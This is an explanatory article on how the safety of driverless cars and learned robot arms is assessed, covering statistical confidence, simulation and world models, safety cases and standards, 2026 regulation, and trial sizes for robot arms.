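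Take the summer evidence alone. One starting point that fits the assessor's beliefs is an 80 per cent chance that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 20 per cent chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. With the lower rate, the car would get through 200 scenarios without a failure 98.0 per cent of the time. With the higher rate, it would do so 81.9 per cent of the time. After 200 clean scenarios, confidence in the claim is:

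(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 0.827

Confidence has risen only from 80 to 82.7 per cent, because 200 scenarios hardly distinguish the two rates.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Their exact numbers are doubtful, because they give 84.4 per cent as the lowest possible confidence after 200 summer scenarios with no winter evidence, but the starting point above fits all their conditions and gives 82.7 per cent. Still, the method shows how an assessor can give old evidence much less weight instead of accepting or rejecting all of it.

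Their example changes the season but not the software, and they leave software updates to future work. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a related method to new software that engineers believe is better than the old. That belief can be wrong. For example, Waymo presumably expected an improvement from the update that led its cars to drive past school buses.

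Engineers can support the belief by running the old and new versions through the same recorded and simulated scenes. In a hypothetical test of a million scenes, if the two versions behave alike in 990,000, engineers can concentrate on the other 10,000. They should also rerun every scene in which an earlier version failed. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which uses Wayve's end-to-end system as its case study, includes this kind of analysis of what a change affects. The analysis is easier for a modular system, where a change to the braking software may have no way to affect lane detection.

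A company can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few cars first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes expanding a fleet in stages, as safe driving improves the most cautious forecast of its future safety. If ten cars drive a total of 100,000 miles without a failure, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 per 100,000 miles. That might justify expanding to twenty cars, but not to a thousand.

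### Ways to need fewer miles

A simulator whose traffic reacts to the car can run thousands of merges at once without endangering anyone. Its results depend on how the simulated drivers behave. If they brake more readily than real drivers, a car that pushes into small gaps will look safe. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of driving tests described earlier can't rule this out, because none of them measured driving on real roads.

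Engineers can check a simulator against real driving for common events, for example by comparing how hard drivers brake for a merging car on the road and in the simulator. Rare failures are harder to check because they require so much driving. To confirm a simulated failure rate of one in a million merges, engineers would need about 3 million real merges without a failure, which is the driving they wanted to avoid by using a simulator. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, report that researchers still lack rigorous methods for measuring how realistic a simulator is and converting that measurement into a level of risk.

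Engineers can search for situations that make the car fail instead of simulating ordinary traffic. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for the planner in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They used the planner's code to identify 80 possible changes of situation, such as going from lane following to an unprotected left turn. They combined many of these with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles, then kept altering the scenarios that came closest to causing a failure. The car failed if it collided with something, stopped moving or didn't complete its trip.

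Running 20,635 tests revealed 520 hazardous behaviours with 15 underlying causes. Patches for four of these causes fixed the problems without obvious side effects. But the tests left more than a third of the possible decision outcomes in the planner's code untried, so there may well be more causes.

Kim and colleagues' car failed in 2.5 per cent of the tests, but that isn't a crash rate, because the program was searching for failures. Zhao and colleagues add that a search may find faults that hardly matter. They cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults can improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

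To estimate a crash rate, engineers have to weight each simulated result by how often the situation occurs on the road. Say drivers cut in sharply once every 10,000 miles on the road, and a simulator makes them do it every 10 miles. Each simulated crash after a sharp cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a method of this kind, which used trained simulated drivers, reduced the necessary testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. But the weights can be wrong. If drivers actually cut in sharply every 1,000 miles, the estimated rate of crashes after sharp cut-ins is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of.

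Real crashes provide test situations that are known to occur. In 2021 Waymo engineers published reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in which their software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because eliminating speeding and drunk driving is enough to prevent many crashes.

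Reconstructions of human crashes can be wrong about speeds and positions, and nobody knows how the other driver would have reacted to a different car. They also contain only the mistakes that people make, so they would be unlikely to include anything like the dragging in San Francisco.

The newest kind of simulator is the learned world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's sensors will show after each action. In February 2026 Waymo described one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates both camera and lidar data and can produce events that its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

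In 2025 Google DeepMind compared the predictions of one such model, a video model for robot arms, with more than 1,600 real trials covering eight versions of its Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. The model predicted well which versions would do better. That helps in choosing a version to develop further, but a company that wants to show its robot is safe needs to know how often it fails.

A world model can also make a dangerous mistake look harmless. It generates what usually happens next, and when a collision is imminent in a recording, the driver usually avoids it at the last moment. A simulated cyclist may therefore swerve out of the way, or fade from the image, when a real one would have been hit. If engineers trained the world model and the driving policy on the same recordings, neither will have learned about situations missing from them, and the test will not reveal that the policy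 lacks this training.

### The safety case

A company therefore ends up with many kinds of evidence, none of which is enough by itself, and has to combine them in its safety case. This starts with a claim, for example that a car can merge safely onto a certain freeway in dry daylight. Below that come smaller claims:

- Perception measures the speed of following cars to within one metre per second.
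- The planner leaves enough room for that error.
- Drivers behind rarely accelerate to close a gap, and the car can abandon the merge if they do.
- Together, the other claims are enough to make the merge safe.

Each claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them. Separate tests of the parts don't cover the last claim. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, regulators at their workshop wanted the argument to include its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They also wanted tests to show that the robot's AI and its safety system are independent of each other.

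ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, which is how Koopman describes the Cruise crash. It divides hazardous scenarios into those that engineers know about and those they don't. For known scenarios, engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then test the integrated system. For unknown ones, they have to search by operating the whole vehicle, for example on long drives or in randomised simulations. Under the standard, tests of the parts are therefore necessary but can't replace tests of the whole.

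UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product, including its maintenance and updates. It sets no minimum number of miles or maximum crash rate. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. A supplier can write a separate case for a part such as a lidar, based on stated assumptions about the vehicle. The vehicle's maker must then show that those assumptions hold.

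UL 4600 also requires companies to choose measurements that would reveal a mistake in the safety case, and to keep taking them after launch. One bad incident doesn't necessarily prove the case wrong. Koopman advises checking the fleet's history to see whether the incident was the one-in-100-million event the case allowed for or part of a trend.

The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that it was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer can help, but only if the company gives them access to the evidence and time to examine it.

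Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that current standards concentrate on hazards engineers have identified and carry over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles. In a separate paper on what counts as safe enough, they say that beating the average human driver isn't sufficient. In an invented example, robot cars reduce a city's total road deaths from 100 a year to 60, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. The average improves even though the cars have moved some of the risk from passengers to people on foot.

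### Regulation in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel UN Regulation. The rules require a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Companies must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on how their vehicles perform after launch, according to a summary of the proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

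The rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group behind the drafts, told the forum in March, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. They don't set one score that every car must reach. This suits a system whose failures depend on how its parts combine, because a fixed list of tests would cover few of the combinations. It also makes the outcome depend on how well each country's authorities can judge a long technical argument. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

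As of August 2026, the United States had no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. In 2019, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA later proposed a voluntary safety evaluation programme, AV STEP, but withdrew it on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On the same day, it proposed to allow driverless cars without a brake pedal.

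A month later, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the country's first performance standards for driverless cars. It also exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight existing standards, which cover things like wipers, mirrors and brakes. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for two years, but NHTSA controls their operation through authorisations that it can widen as the technology matures. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) calls this a meaningful departure from the usual fixed standards. The arrangement resembles the staged releases described above, with a regulator deciding when to expand.

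NHTSA has also started to complain about how the whole car behaves. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, it said it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and cones. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that two weeks later the Transportation Secretary asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory. A House bill introduced in February would set up a national crash database and stop states from banning automated vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026).

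### Trials of robot arms

Many published comparisons of learned robot arms rest on too few trials. If an arm succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is 78 to 97 per cent. For another arm that succeeds in 40 of 50, the interval is 66 to 90 per cent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80 and 90 per cent, researchers need about 200 trials of each arm.

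The people running the trials can also bias them without meaning to, for example by placing a cup where their own policy handles it best. In a 2025 study of policies trained on many tasks at once, Toyota Research Institute guarded against this by randomizing the order of the trials and not telling operators which policy they were running. The team ran about 1,800 real trials, usually 50 for each policy on each task, and more than 47,000 in simulation. Policies first trained on many tasks needed a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task as policies trained from scratch.

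RoboArena, a project that Pranav Atreya, Karl Pertsch and colleagues described in 2025, compares policies across laboratories. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The project combined more than 600 comparisons from seven universities into a ranking of seven policies. Because each evaluator invents tasks, the ranking covers far more variety than one laboratory could set up. But seven policies make 21 pairs, so each pair has about 29 direct comparisons. If one policy wins 60 per cent of 29 comparisons, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, although the ranking reduces this by also using indirect comparisons.

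These studies measure whether the arm finishes its task, but a person within reach of it needs to know how often it moves dangerously. By the 3/p rule, 50 trials without a dangerous movement show only that such movements happen in fewer than about 6 per cent of trials. Even 1,800 such trials would only bring that limit down to one in 600, so an arm that performs 600 tasks a day could still move dangerously about once a day. The trials would also have to include people who reach in unexpectedly, because an arm that is safe at an empty table may not be safe near a hand.

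For this reason, engineers normally protect people with a separate system that limits the arm's force or stops it when someone comes close. They can calculate how close a person can get before the system must respond. Suppose a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards it at 0.5, and the system takes 0.4 seconds to detect the hand and stop the arm. If the arm is treated as moving at full speed until it stops, the system must begin to respond while the hand is at least 0.84 metres away. Retraining the learned policy doesn't affect this calculation, but the protection still depends on sensors detecting the hand and on stopping being safe. An arm that stops while holding a pan of hot oil may still hurt someone, and a humanoid that loses power falls over.

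### Evidence for one car on one freeway

Suppose a driverless car has to merge onto one particular freeway from its on-ramps, in dry daylight, and the company and the regulator agree on a target of at most one injury crash per million merges. (All the numbers here are invented.) Proving by driving alone that the car meets this target would take 3 million merges without an injury crash or a significant update. With 500 cars that each merge 20 times a day, that would take 300 days.

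Before carrying its first passenger, the company could show how accurately perception measures the speed of following cars, using drives in which its own software was in control. It could run the perfect-information experiment in simulation to find out whether errors in perception and prediction make each other worse. On a test track, it could have a driver close the gap at the last moment, or make perception lose the following car for half a second. It would also need an independent checker with its own sensors, and evidence of how often the checker and the planner fail in the same merges.

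The company also needs evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. It could start with ten cars, each with a human supervisor, and count how often the driver behind has to brake hard, which happens often enough to measure. If the simulator predicted hard braking in 2 per cent of merges and the supervised cars cause it in 6 per cent of 3,000 merges, the simulator is wrong about these drivers, and the company can't yet rely on the simulator's estimate of the crash rate.

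If the two agree, the company can remove the supervisors and add cars in stages. It should state in advance what would make it reduce the fleet, such as a rise in hard braking or a single crash of a kind the safety case had ruled out. After each update, it would rerun the simulations and track tests and return to a small number of cars. It would also have to collect new evidence before using the same ramps in the rain.
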